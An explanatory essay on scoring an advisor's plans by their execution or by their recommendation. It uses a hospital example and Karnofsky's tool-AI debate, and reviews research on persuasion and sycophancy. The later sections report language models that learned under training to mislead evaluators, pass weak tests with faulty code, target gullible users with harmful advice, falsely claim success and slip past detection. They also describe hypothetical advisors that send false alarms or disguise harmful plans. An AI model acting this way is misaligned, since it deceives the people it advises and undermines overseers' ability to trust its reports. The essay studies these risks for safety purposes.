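# Scoring a proposed plan by its execution or by its recommendation

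## What are the two ways of scoring a proposed plan?

An advisor is a computer system whose only output is a recommendation. A route planner, for example, displays a route and leaves the driving to a person. An advisor proposes plans, which are descriptions of actions that someone else may carry out, and it needs to score them to choose which one to recommend. It can score a plan by the value of what would happen if somebody carried it out, or by the value of what would happen if the advisor recommended it. The second score depends on whether anyone follows the advice and on whatever else the advice causes. The two scores often agree, but they can also rank the same plans in opposite order.

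A hospital board asks an advisor how to reduce infections on its wards. Plan A closes the wards in turn and rebuilds their ventilation. Plan B adds washbasins and pays someone to check that staff use them. The advisor sends the board a memo proposing the plan that scores higher, and this memo is the recommendation. The chance that the board adopts the plan is the adoption probability, a. If the board turns the plan down, the hospital continues its current hygiene campaign, which is the fallback and has value V0. The executor is the person, group or machine that the advisor assumes will carry out the plan when scoring it. This might be the ward staff and a local building firm, but the advisor could also assume a crew of specialists whom the hospital could never hire, which would give the plan a different score.

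### The two definitions

The notation do(X = x) means setting a variable X to the value x from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains that observing X = x also gives us evidence about X's causes, whereas an intervention cuts X off from those causes and can change only X's effects.

Let U be the value of the outcome, which for the hospital is the number of infections it avoids in a year, and let E stand for the expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The execution score of a plan p is

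S_exec(p) = E[U | do(plan p is carried out)]

and the recommendation score of the same plan in a wording w is

S_rec(p, w) = E[U | do(p is recommended in wording w)].

The wording w appears only in the recommendation score. Two memos that propose the same ventilation works, one dull and one gripping, share an execution score, and their recommendation scores can lie far apart. Nor does it matter to the execution score how the hospital came to rebuild its ventilation. The board may have read the memo, or had the idea itself, or obeyed a ministry. (Writing such an intervention into a causal model takes more care than the short notation suggests.)

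There is a similar distinction in medicine between the effect of prescribing a drug and the effect of taking it. Patients often don't take the drugs they are prescribed, so prescribing a drug that works well can do little good.

### How the scores are related

Suppose the board either carries out the plan or does not, with nothing in between. After a recommendation there are then two cases, and the expected value is the average of the two, each weighted by its chance:

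S_rec(p, w) = a(p, w) · E[U | adopted, do(p is recommended in w)] + (1 − a(p, w)) · E[U | not adopted, do(p is recommended in w)]

So far this is only bookkeeping, and it holds whatever the board is like. The useful version puts simpler quantities in place of the two expectations. Write V(p) for the execution score. If the plan is worth V(p) when the board adopts it, and the hospital gets V0 when the board does not, then

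S_rec(p, w) = a(p, w) · V(p) + (1 − a(p, w)) · V0.

The same equation can be written as S_rec = V0 + a · (V(p) − V0). A recommendation is worth the fallback plus a fraction a of what the plan would add.

Those substitutions are legitimate under three conditions:

- The message acts only through the plan being carried out. Any other effect it has on the world is a side effect of the message.
- The plan does as well among those who choose it as it would if someone imposed it.
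- Rejection leaves the fallback unchanged.

Statisticians have derived the formula for other purposes. Rahier, Héliou and colleagues (2020), in *Individual Treatment Prescription Effect Estimation in a Low Compliance Setting*, prove a version of it for outcomes that either happen or don't, such as a patient's recovery. The chance of recovery after a prescription equals the chance without the drug, plus the effect of taking the drug multiplied by the probability that the patient takes it. Zhou (2023), in *Mind the Gap*, studies planners who can encourage people to accept a treatment or a public benefit but cannot compel them, and also separates how people respond to encouragement from how well the treatment works. Zhou calculates the expected outcome of recommending the treatment to everyone as the chance that people accept it times the outcome with treatment, plus the chance that they refuse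 it times the outcome without it, averaged over people's observed characteristics.

### A worked example

Say the existing hygiene campaign prevents 20 infections a year, so V0 = 20. Rebuilding the ventilation would prevent 100, but it is expensive and disruptive, and the board would adopt it with probability 0.3. The washbasins would prevent 60, and the board would adopt them with probability 0.9.

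| Plan and memo | S_exec | a | S_rec |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first memo | 100 | 0.3 | 0.3 · 100 + 0.7 · 20 = 44 |
| B | 60 | 0.9 | 0.9 · 60 + 0.1 · 20 = 56 |
| A, reworded memo | 100 | 0.8 | 0.8 · 100 + 0.2 · 20 = 84 |

An advisor that ranks plans by execution recommends the ventilation works, 100 against 60. An advisor that ranks them by recommendation, and can offer only the first memo, recommends the washbasins, 56 against 44. Both have the facts right, and they agree on what each plan would do and how the board would react.

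Suppose the advisor rewrites the memo for plan A so that the chance of adoption, a, rises to 0.8. Plan A's recommendation score rises from 44 to 84, overtaking the washbasin plan's 56. Its execution score stays at 100 because the ventilation works are unchanged. Plan A's recommendation score is 20 + 80a, so any wording that raises a above 0.45 puts it ahead of the washbasin plan. An advisor that searches for a high S_rec can therefore change the plan or the wording, and better wording can raise the score as much as a better plan. The formula does not distinguish clear explanation from persuasion, since both enter it through a.

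The two scores are equal when a = 1. According to *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022), most algorithmic recommendations come from optimisation problems that assume perfect implementation, which is the a = 1 case. A designer who makes that assumption ranks plans by their execution without having to choose between the scores.

### When the simple formula fails

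Each of the three conditions can fail in quite ordinary ways, and the hospital's numbers show how much that matters.

The message itself can have side effects. If the first memo quotes the hospital's infection figures, nurses who read them might wash their hands more often and prevent 5 infections a year, whatever the board decides. The recommendation score of plan A would then be 49 instead of 44. Its execution score would stay the same, because those 5 infections have nothing to do with ventilation. Under the simple formula, S_rec always lies between V0 and V(p), so a recommendation score outside that range is a sign that one of the conditions has failed.

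The fallback can also change. A board that resents the memo might reject plan A and, in the same meeting, cancel the hygiene campaign to look decisive about costs. Rejection then leaves the hospital with 0 instead of 20, and S_rec drops to 30.

Economists group these two problems under the exclusion restriction, the assumption that an offer or an assignment changes outcomes only by changing who takes the treatment. They disagree about how easy it is to accept. Zhou calls it typically mild for encouragements. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) treats it as a strong assumption that researchers have to defend case by case, and considers its most important part to be that the offer makes no difference to people who would refuse the treatment regardless. The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks. One of Zhou's case studies concerns reminders to renew food benefits in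 the United States, which give recipients little they can use for any other purpose. A long, well-argued memo to people in charge of a hospital contains many facts and forecasts that they can use elsewhere, including when they reject it. The stricter view therefore seems safer for an advisor that writes prose.

The remaining condition concerns which hospitals adopt the plan. Suppose the advisor writes to many hospitals, half of them large and half small. The ventilation works avoid 160 infections at a large hospital and 40 at a small one, so the average is still 100. Large hospitals adopt the plan with probability 0.6 and small ones never do, so overall adoption is still 0.3. Because only large hospitals adopt, and the works do the most good there, the true recommendation score is 0.3 · 160 + 0.7 · 20 = 62. The simple formula gives 44. If plan B still scores 56, the simple formula wrongly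 ranks plan B first.

The formula can be repaired here by applying it to large and small hospitals separately, which gives 104 and 20, and averaging the results to get 62. Zhou and Rahier and colleagues in effect do this by letting every term depend on a person's observed characteristics. The repair works only if the advisor can see the characteristics that matter, so it fails if boards refuse because of something they know about their own buildings that appears in no record. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* also points out that people who never take a treatment leave no data on how they would have fared with it. Grouping people by their characteristics cannot fill this gap. The execution score covers those people too, since it measures what happens if the plan goes ahead, including where nobody would have chosen it.

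V0 can also be misread. It is the value of not following the plan, which can differ from the value of having said nothing. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) illustrates the difference with a model of hiring in which each manager has a decision ready for when the algorithm recommends hiring, recommends against it, or sends no message. Some managers comply, some ignore the message, and some always do the opposite of what it recommends. Others change their decision whenever a message arrives, whichever one it is.

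In the hospital example, a board that ignores advice and had already decided to rebuild will rebuild, so S_rec for plan A is 100, though the advisor has contributed nothing. A defiant board that would have rebuilt if left alone will now refuse, so S_rec is 20 and the memo has lowered the result by 80. The formula gives the right score in both cases, but it doesn't measure the difference the advice made unless nobody would have carried out the plan unprompted. Rahier and colleagues make this assumption, which they call one-sided non-compliance, and conclude from it that the effect of prescribing a treatment equals the effect of taking it times the probability of taking it.

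### Karnofsky's tool AI

The choice between the scores came up in a debate about whether advanced AI could be safe if it only gave advice. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation that worked on making future AI "friendly". One of his objections, reprinted in a discussion post called *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the Institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each on factors like distance and traffic, and displays the best. The user can follow the route or ignore it, and the program has no reason to trick anyone.

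Karnofsky contrasted an agent with a tool by writing a short set of instructions for each. Both first calculate the action A that would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The agent then executes A, whereas the tool summarises the calculation for the user.

He had sketched the program a year earlier, in an email exchange with the programmer Jaan Tallinn. The first sketch in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) has two lines. A function takes some data and a hypothetical action and returns a prediction, and the program prints the prediction. Five days later Karnofsky expanded this into the following search for the best action.

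1. `construct_utility_function(process_user_input())` works out what the user wants and turns it into a scale for grading outcomes. This plays the part of U.
2. A loop goes through `$all_possible_actions`, a list that does not change during the run.
3. For each action, `prediction_function($action,$data)` returns a predicted outcome. The data set stays fixed as well, and Karnofsky supposes that it is larger than any human could process.
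4. The utility function grades the predicted outcome. If the grade beats the best one so far, the program stores the action and its grade as the new leader.
5. After the loop has finished, `report($leading_action)` displays the winner through an interface like that of Google Maps, which breaks the action into parts and shows predictions for different times and under different assumptions.

On its natural reading, this program searches for the plan with the highest execution score. The search is slightly crude because it grades a single predicted outcome, whereas S_exec averages over many, and the results can differ for a risky plan. The loop includes neither the adoption probability nor a term for the fallback. Wording enters only at `report`, after the program has picked the winner. For the hospital's problem, the program returns the ventilation works at 100, however the memo reads and whatever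 the board is likely to think. This part of the design supports Karnofsky's claim about trickery, because a more seductive report cannot raise a score that the program computed before the report existed.

The code doesn't specify who carries out `$action`. In an email of 15 May 2011, Karnofsky had described the display as showing the outcomes "of your following those instructions", which makes the user the executor, but the program doesn't include that information. The omission is easier to see in his 2012 instructions, where the first step is worded identically for the tool and the agent. The agent will carry out action A itself, while the tool's user will have to do it by hand, perhaps slowly and with mistakes. An action that scores best for a fast machine may be a poor choice for a person, so the identically worded step describes two different calculations.

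Karnofsky thought that `prediction_function` was the only part that had to exceed what humans and computers could already do, and he asked Tallinn which function worried him. Tallinn named the same one, then asked how capable such a predictor would have to be and how easily someone could wrap a loop around it that acted on its answers. A commenter on the 2012 post raised a different problem with the function. It might predict what follows from `do(humans implement $action)` or from `do(this computation outputs $action)`, and it might also infer something about the state of the world from the fact that humans eventually took the action.

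The commenter presented this as one of several tricky questions that remain when an agent becomes a tool, but it matters more than that. `do(humans implement $action)` gives the execution score with humans as the executor, and `do(this computation outputs $action)` gives the recommendation score. A programmer could switch from the first to the second inside `prediction_function` without changing any other line, and the hospital would then get washbasins instead of ventilation. If the entries in `$all_possible_actions` were finished memos, the program would also choose among wordings by their effect on the board, and the argument that it has no reason to trick anyone would no longer hold. The safety claim therefore depends on what `prediction_function` predicts, which the pseudocode does not specify.

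Some of the disagreement that followed seems to come from the two sides having different scores in mind. In *Tools versus agents*, a reply to Karnofsky, Stuart Armstrong imagines a plan that consists of killing named people one after another. An agent could simply start, but he argues that a tool could not even propose the plan, because people would become suspicious after the first deaths and stop, making it an inefficient way to achieve anything. He concludes that a tool would offer only plans that people could not stop once they had begun, and most likely plans so seductive that nobody would want to. This reasoning makes people's reaction part of the score. Under S_exec, if "carried out" means carried out to the end, people's refusal to continue does not affect the score. The murderous plan is scored as if completed, and making it more attractive does not raise its score. Such a plan could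 still score well and appear on the list, but that is a different problem from the one Armstrong describes.

One commenter on Armstrong's post came close to saying so. The commenter distinguished producing plans in order to maximise P from producing plans that would maximise P if implemented, using a request for a sturdy bridge as an example. As the commenter understood Armstrong's version, the AI selects a list of plans so that, once the operators have seen it, either they pick a plan and build a sturdy bridge or a sturdy bridge comes about in some other way. If the list alarmed the operators into hiring an engineer, for example, the resulting bridge would be a side effect of the message. It would count towards the list's recommendation score but not towards the execution score of any plan on it.

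## What does scoring a plan by its recommendation reward?

By the simple formula, recommending a plan adds a · (V(p) − V0) to the fallback, where a is the probability of adoption and V(p) − V0 is the plan's gain. A 10% rise in either factor raises the product by 10%. In the hospital example, the ventilation works have a gain of 80 prevented infections and the first memo has a 0.3 probability of adoption, so the recommendation adds 24. It would add 26.4 if an engineer improved the design enough to raise the gain to 88, or if an editor improved the memo enough to raise the probability of adoption to 0.33.

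An advisor that searches for a high S_rec will work on whatever is easiest to improve by 1%. Improving ventilation takes engineering knowledge and has physical limits, whereas a language model can rewrite a memo in a few seconds. Better wording has a limit too, because a cannot exceed 1. The washbasin plan starts at a = 0.9, so better wording can multiply what it adds by at most 1.11, compared with 3.3 for the ventilation plan, which starts at a = 0.3. The reward for persuasion is therefore largest for plans with big predicted gains that people are inclined to refuse.

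Suppose plan C replaces the cleaning staff with a cheaper contractor and would prevent only 10 infections a year, compared with 20 under the fallback. Its gain is −10, so every rise in adoption lowers its score, and the advisor would do better to discourage the board from adopting it. As long as the simple formula holds and the advisor's values and forecasts are right, S_rec rewards persuasion only towards plans that beat the fallback. Warnings about manipulative advisors often omit this safeguard.

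Scoring a plan by its recommendation fails if the advisor is wrong. Suppose the advisor predicts that the ventilation works will prevent 100 infections, but they would actually prevent 10. The reworded memo raises the chance of adoption from 0.3 to 0.8, which raises the predicted score but lowers the true expected result from 17 infections prevented to 12. The board's reluctance was limiting the damage from the bad forecast, and the reworded memo removed most of that protection. An advisor with the wrong values causes the same problem, and side effects of the message can cause harm even when the plan is sound.

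Persuasion can also be objectionable when it leads to a good outcome. U counts only infections, but the board may also care about not disturbing dying patients or about being able to defend its spending in public. Even if U included these concerns, it would give no weight to the board reaching its own decision. A designer could add a penalty for manipulation, but would first have to define which ways of changing a board's mind count as manipulation.

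### Persuasive wording

How much an advisor can gain from wording depends on how much words change people's opinions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured this in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In most of the experiments, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes. The AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

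The study's closest measure to an adoption probability is the share of opponents who changed sides, since an opinion rating is not a probability of adoption. Of people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human persuader.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. *Evaluating Language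 Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises similar results from earlier experiments, in which factual richness mattered more than personalisation or model size, although studies of personalisation disagree.

This looks like an easy way for an advisor that searches through possible memos to raise a. The advisor can add claims, and readers will have trouble telling which ones are false. Limiting a memo's length might reduce persuasion more than restricting its tone, though nobody in these experiments tested that on plans.

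A further experiment measured an action by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after the conversation. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Much of the difference came from larger gifts, since the share of people who gave anything was only 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI. The difference in that share is the better guide when a board can only accept or reject a plan.

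The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect on donations. A board that has been talked into a two-year building programme therefore has time to change its mind, unless it signs an irrevocable contract straight away.

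The researchers told the AI systems to persuade and gave them the strategy. The results show how much a capable system can persuade people when asked to, which gives a rough idea of how much persuasion could raise a. They don't show that an advisor scored on S_rec would find these methods by itself, and none of the systems was choosing between plans. The participants were paid volunteers with little at stake, so a hospital board with its own engineers might be harder to persuade.

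### Plans that please

An advisor can also raise adoption by proposing a different plan. Under the simple formula, the plan with the larger product of adoption probability and gain scores higher. The board is three times as likely to adopt the washbasins (0.9) as the ventilation works (0.3), so the ventilation works need more than three times the gain to score higher. The washbasins gain 40, so the ventilation works would have to gain more than 120 and prevent more than 140 infections.

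In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) analyse a closely related rule. In their model, an agent knows the values of two projects, b₁ and b₂, and recommends one to a decision maker who doesn't know them. If a project goes ahead, both receive its value, so they agree about which project is better. They disagree only about the value of doing neither, which is b₀ to the decision maker and zero to the agent. If she accepts project i with probability qᵢ when he recommends it, his best strategy is to recommend project 1 whenever q₁b₁ exceeds q₂b₂. This is the recommendation score with q in place of a and a fallback worth zero.

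Their example shows how the agent comes to distort his advice. Project 1 is worth 1 or 7, and project 2 is worth 4 or 6, with equal chances. Doing neither is worth 5.25 to the decision maker.

1. Suppose the agent always names the better project. Project 1 is better only when it is worth 7, so a recommendation of project 1 tells her that it is worth 7. Project 2 is better whenever project 1 is worth 1, so a recommendation of project 2 tells her only that it is worth 4 or 6, an average of 5.
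2. She therefore accepts project 1 and refuses project 2, because 5 is less than 5.25.
3. Knowing this, the agent stops naming project 2. When project 1 is worth 1, he would rather have 1 than nothing.
4. The situation settles when she always accepts project 1 and accepts project 2 a quarter of the time. If the projects are worth 1 and 4, he expects 1 from recommending either, and he names the worse one 40% of the time.

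Because the agent sometimes holds project 2 back when it is worth only 4, its average value when he does recommend it rises to exactly 5.25, and she becomes willing to accept it. The distortion still lowers her expected value to 5.7, from the 6 she would get if the better project always went ahead. The agent favours the project that looks better once an expert has picked it over the other, even though its average value is lower, 4 against 5.

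Che and colleagues prove a more general version for values that vary continuously. When doing neither is unattractive, the agent gives honest advice and the decision maker follows it. As doing neither becomes more attractive, the agent panders more, and beyond a certain point the decision maker ignores the advice altogether. They apply this to university hiring, where a committee might propose a candidate from a lesser-known department only if that candidate is much better than a rival from a famous one, because the dean would otherwise refuse.

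The theorem does not directly apply to an advisor that uses the correct S_rec. In the model, the conflict arises because the agent places no value on the decision maker's fallback, whereas S_rec includes the fallback's full value, V0. If the projects were worth 1 and 4 and the fallback 5.25, this advisor would want the decision maker to choose neither project. A designer who leaves V0 out, perhaps by rewarding the advisor only for projects that go ahead, brings the conflict back.

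Even with V0 included, S_rec favours plans that people already like when cost, habit or dislike of building work makes some plans less likely to be adopted. If the advisor can send only the first memo, the washbasins are the better recommendation. But the board never hears about a plan that could prevent 100 infections, so it cannot ask what would make that plan affordable.

Language models already tend to approve of what their users do. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did, even when users mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone. The flattering replies also made people trust the models more. This matters for S_rec because trust raises the adoption probability of whatever the model recommends next. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve users' well-being,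 traces this tendency to training. If the people who label training examples reward affirmation, models learn to endorse doubtful ideas and risky actions because such replies do well in short evaluations. The paper cites OpenAI's withdrawal of overly flattering updates as a sign that the problem is not rare.

A friendly manner can do similar harm. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that fine-tuning models to sound warmer raised their rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on the original prompts and by 11.0 points when the prompt included one of the user's beliefs.

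These results describe something like pandering, but the systems were responding to what a user had already done or believed, not ranking plans by their chance of adoption. The figures are also hard to combine because researchers use "sycophancy" for different behaviours, as *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) points out.

### Overstated advice

Many plans contain a quantity, and people can follow them partway. Suppose the board intends to buy 60 air filters and the advisor works out that 100 would be best. The board averages its own number with the advisor's. If the advisor recommends 100, the board buys 80, so the advisor has to recommend 140 to get the board to buy 100.

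S_rec therefore ranks "buy 140" above "buy 100", although 140 is too many by the advisor's own model. S_exec ranks 100 first. An advisor that follows S_exec gives the board an honest figure, but the wards end up with 80 filters, which is a worse result than recommending 140 would produce.

Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, derive the size of the exaggeration. Let μ₀ be the figure the decision maker starts with, r the advisor's target, and k the weight of the advice relative to the decision maker's own view. If nobody else gives advice, the advisor should say

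r + (r − μ₀)/k.

With μ₀ = 60, r = 100 and k = 1, this comes to 140. If the board gives the advisor half as much weight as its own view, k is 0.5 and the figure rises to 180, so the advisor gains more by exaggerating when people trust it less.

They mainly study what happens when the decision maker might also ask a personal AI assistant. Suppose the board's assistant would say 80 and the board trusts it as much as it trusts the advisor. If the board is certain to ask, the advisor should say 160, because 60, 80 and 160 average 100. If the board is only 50% likely to ask, the best single figure is about 146. The board then buys 103 filters if it doesn't consult the assistant and about 95 if it does. The adjustment is largest when the board trusts the assistant moderately. When the board trusts the assistant very highly, exaggeration has too little effect to be worth much.

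Liu and Sinchaisri also ran a forecasting game in which 69 people played city managers and received prepared numbers labelled as advice from different sources. When two AI sources gave advice, participants gave their own first guess roughly a third of the weight. The researchers then shifted one source's figure to cancel the other's error. Final forecasts were more accurate on average than with unadjusted advice, though some error remained. Because a misleading figure can make people's forecasts more accurate, the incentive to give one is harder to dismiss than an incentive to flatter.

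The exaggeration misleads anyone who reads the figure differently than the advisor expects. In the model, the decision maker treats the advice as a sincere estimate and does not try to work out the advisor's strategy. A board that trusted the advisor completely would buy 140 filters. A board that discovered the exaggeration would probably start to discount the advisor's figures, and with a lower k the advisor would have to exaggerate even more. The experiment was too short and small to show how that would develop, and its advice came from fixed numbers that the researchers had written in advance.

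An advisor rewarded for accurate forecasts has a separate reason to misstate them. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) shows that the advisor can gain by steering people towards whichever action is easier to predict.

### Messages that work without being followed

A recommendation can also score highly when nobody carries out the plan, or when it contains no plan. During the 2012 debate about tool AI, a forum commenter imagined a patient who asks a machine how to get rid of a disease as cheaply as possible. The machine replies that there is no cure, that the patient will soon die, and that its report is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide. By the machine's standard, the answer was a complete success because the disease is gone and the treatment cost nothing.

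The machine in this example has two faults. Its values are wrong, because they count the disease and the cost but not the patient's life. It is also scored by S_rec, so it gets credit for what the patient does after reading the message. Correcting the values would remove the incentive to give this particular answer. Switching to S_exec without correcting them would leave a different danger, because a plan to kill the patient would still score well. But the plan would have to appear on the screen as a plan, which the patient could refuse, and any despair the message caused would not raise its score.

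The same thing can happen with sensible values, when U measures exactly what the hospital wants. Suppose the advisor falsely tells the hospital that inspectors will arrive unannounced within the month, and attaches a plan that no board could afford. The board ignores the plan, but the frightened staff wash their hands constantly and prevent 70 more infections that year. The message scores 20 + 70 = 90, more than the 84 that the ventilation works score with their best memo, so the advisor's best option is the false alarm.

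The simple formula leaves out side effects of the message, so with a = 0 it predicts a score of only V0, which is 20. An advisor that scored plans with this formula would have no reason to send the false alarm. An advisor that predicted everything that follows from sending the message would find that plan, so its greater accuracy makes it more dangerous.

### People's reactions as a filter

The 2012 debate also included a defence of counting people's reactions. A commenter on Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* observed that the effects of proposing a plan depend mostly on how the operators judge it. This could push the system towards deceptive and seductive plans, but it could also make its plans more reasonable. Operators would refuse a plan to kill everyone, so proposing one would achieve nothing.

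Another commenter objected that a tool doesn't try to bring anything about, but reports which plans give the highest value of some measure P. The first commenter replied that this depends on whether P includes the operators' response to seeing the plan, which is the difference between S_rec and S_exec. If P leaves out their response, it might become harder to say what makes a plan good, since it is natural to judge a plan by its consequences. Using the execution score resolves part of this worry, because that score is still based on the consequences of carrying out the plan.

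The defence is stronger than it may look, because the board's good sense can make up for a badly chosen U. Suppose that closing the hospital would prevent 300 infections a year, because a closed hospital has none. If U counts only infections, S_exec ranks closure first by a wide margin. Under S_rec, a frank memo recommending closure might have a 1% chance of success, so closure scores 20 + 0.01 · 280 = 22.8, far below the washbasins at 56.

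But the filter works only while the board understands what it is reading. If a memo described the plan as "moving inpatient services to partner sites", an adoption probability of just 13% would be enough for it to overtake the washbasins. Armstrong's post gives a more drastic version of this problem. A system that judges its summaries by whether people will later agree that they were good could describe killing everyone as curing everyone. It might even propose a plan that alters people's minds until they agree. Multiplying by the probability of adoption eliminates openly terrible plans but rewards disguised ones, so the argument depends on how well people spot bad proposals that someone has optimised to win their approval.

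Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on answers to questions and on computer programs. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model to produce outputs that people rate highly, usually with a second model that predicts their ratings. The researchers applied it to two small models of about 7 billion parameters, then asked 35 experienced readers to judge answers about long passages within three minutes and 10 students to judge programs within ten minutes.

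Evaluators' approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points across three set-ups, while correctness barely changed. In one of the reading set-ups, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% afterwards. The trained model learned to select or invent supporting evidence. On the programming task, the evaluators tended to check programs with a few simple tests, and the training rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark. The model learned to write faulty programs that also passed the evaluators' tests.

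The training in this experiment rewarded only approval, whereas S_rec multiplies adoption by the plan's gain. Under S_rec, an advisor that could measure gains correctly would get nothing from winning approval for a useless answer. The result therefore applies most to advisors that learn what a good plan is from people's ratings, because approval raises both adoption and their estimate of the gain. The evaluators also worked under tight time limits and judged answers they never had to act on, so a board with months to consider a plan might catch more errors.

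In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied something closer to advice that people act on. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, an undecided user asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who tried it enjoyed it in the short run and tended to rate the rest of the conversation higher. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of the simulated users took the harmful action.

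The model here was rewarded through the user's action, as in S_rec, but with the user's rating in place of U. When its tool failed in a booking task, the trained model sometimes claimed success, and sometimes went further and changed what the user wanted by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

In a setting that resembled therapy, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the users gullible enough to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from hints in their background and encourage them, while giving the others appropriate advice. This suggests that under S_rec, an advisor writing to many hospitals could send misleading memos only to the boards most likely to believe them. Inspectors who read a random sample of the memos would find almost nothing wrong. In the study, standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect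 the change in the trained models, and using another model to filter the training data sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the smoking scenario is unrealistic, and their simulated users may be easier to influence than people are. They also deliberately gave the model the wrong goal, the smoker's satisfaction during the conversation, which is a poor measure of the smoker's health. The experiment shows that persuasion makes a mistaken goal more harmful, as the formula predicts, but it doesn't test an advisor with the right goal.

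## When should an advisor count the chance that its advice is followed?

Giving advice has consequences, like any other act. If the advisor sends the board a memo about ventilation, the outcome for the hospital depends on how the board responds, and the board may refuse. This favours S_rec, which takes account of how people respond.

Allowing for people's response doesn't change the advice if the board is equally likely to adopt every plan and completes whatever it adopts, because the two scores then rank the plans in the same order. The rankings can differ if the board is more likely to adopt some plans than others, as it was with the washbasins, or if it might start a plan and then stop. The second possibility is the better argument for S_rec, because an unfinished plan can do harm that neither the finished plan nor the fallback would do.

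### Plans that stop halfway

Each of the hospital's plans can be split into two steps. In plan A, the board first strips out the old ventilation ducts and then fits new ones. In plan B, it first installs washbasins and then hires someone to check that staff use them. At each step, the board follows the advice with probability θ. If it ignores the first step, it continues the hygiene campaign and prevents 20 infections. If it ignores the second, the work stops there. Washbasins without a checker prevent 40 infections. Stripped ducts spread dust through the wards and cause 100 extra infections, which counts as −100.

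The recommendation scores are then

S_rec(A) = θ² · 100 + θ(1 − θ) · (−100) + (1 − θ) · 20

S_rec(B) = θ² · 60 + θ(1 − θ) · 40 + (1 − θ) · 20

| θ | Recommend A | Recommend B | Send nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 74 | 54 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 34 | 44 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 35 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 28 | 20 |

Rebuilding the ventilation is the best decision, but recommending it is the best advice only when θ is above about 0.78. When θ is below 0.6, the hospital would do better without the memo. Plan B does better at low θ because half of it is still useful. The board does not favour either plan, since θ is the same for both.

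The simple formula misses this because it treats a plan the board abandons as one it rejects. At θ = 0.5 the board completes a plan a quarter of the time, so the formula gives 40 for plan A and 30 for plan B, but the true scores are 10 and 35. The table also shows that more compliance can make things worse, because a memo may persuade a reluctant board to start building but not to finish. A board that never follows advice prevents 20 infections, while one that follows each step of plan A with probability 0.3 prevents 2 on average.

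### The adherence-aware model

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give a general model of this problem. They use a Markov decision process, in which a person moves through a series of states. In each state the person chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. Later rewards count for less, because each period's delay multiplies them by a discount factor λ between 0 and 1. A policy specifies what to do in every state. The model combines these parts:

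- The baseline policy, π_base, is what the person does without advice.
- The recommended policy, π_alg, is what the advisor proposes.
- The adherence level, θ, is the weight that the person gives the recommendation.
- The effective policy, π_eff = θ · π_alg + (1 − θ) · π_base, is what the person ends up doing.

The advisor looks for the recommendation whose effective policy has the highest expected total reward. This scores the recommendation without accounting for how it is worded. The advisor doesn't need to know why people deviate, because Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the same recommendation is best whether people deviate at random or at the worst possible moments, as long as adherence never drops below θ.

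The smallest example has five states. From the start, a person can go to a state that gives a reward of 0.1 once or to a state that gives no reward. From either one, the person can move on to a state that gives a reward of 1 in every later period. The person habitually gets there through the state with no reward. The person never normally visits the state that gives 0.1, but habit there would lead to a trap that gives a reward of −1 in every later period. The advisor recommends collecting the 0.1 and then avoiding the trap.

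With λ = 0.5, the person earns a total of 0.5 without advice and 0.55 by following the advice perfectly. The gain disappears at θ = 0.95. At θ = 0.475 the total is about 0.27, so advice meant to raise the total by 10% has lowered it by about 45%. The baseline policy was harmless only because it kept the person away from the state where it works badly. Similarly, a hospital board may have sensible habits for running wards but none for dealing with half-finished building works.

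The loss has no upper limit. For any θ strictly between 0 and 1 and any number M, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet construct a problem in which advice designed for perfect adherence leaves the person at least M worse off than no advice. They move λ towards 1, so that the permanent loss from the trap keeps growing while the detour's reward stays at 0.1.

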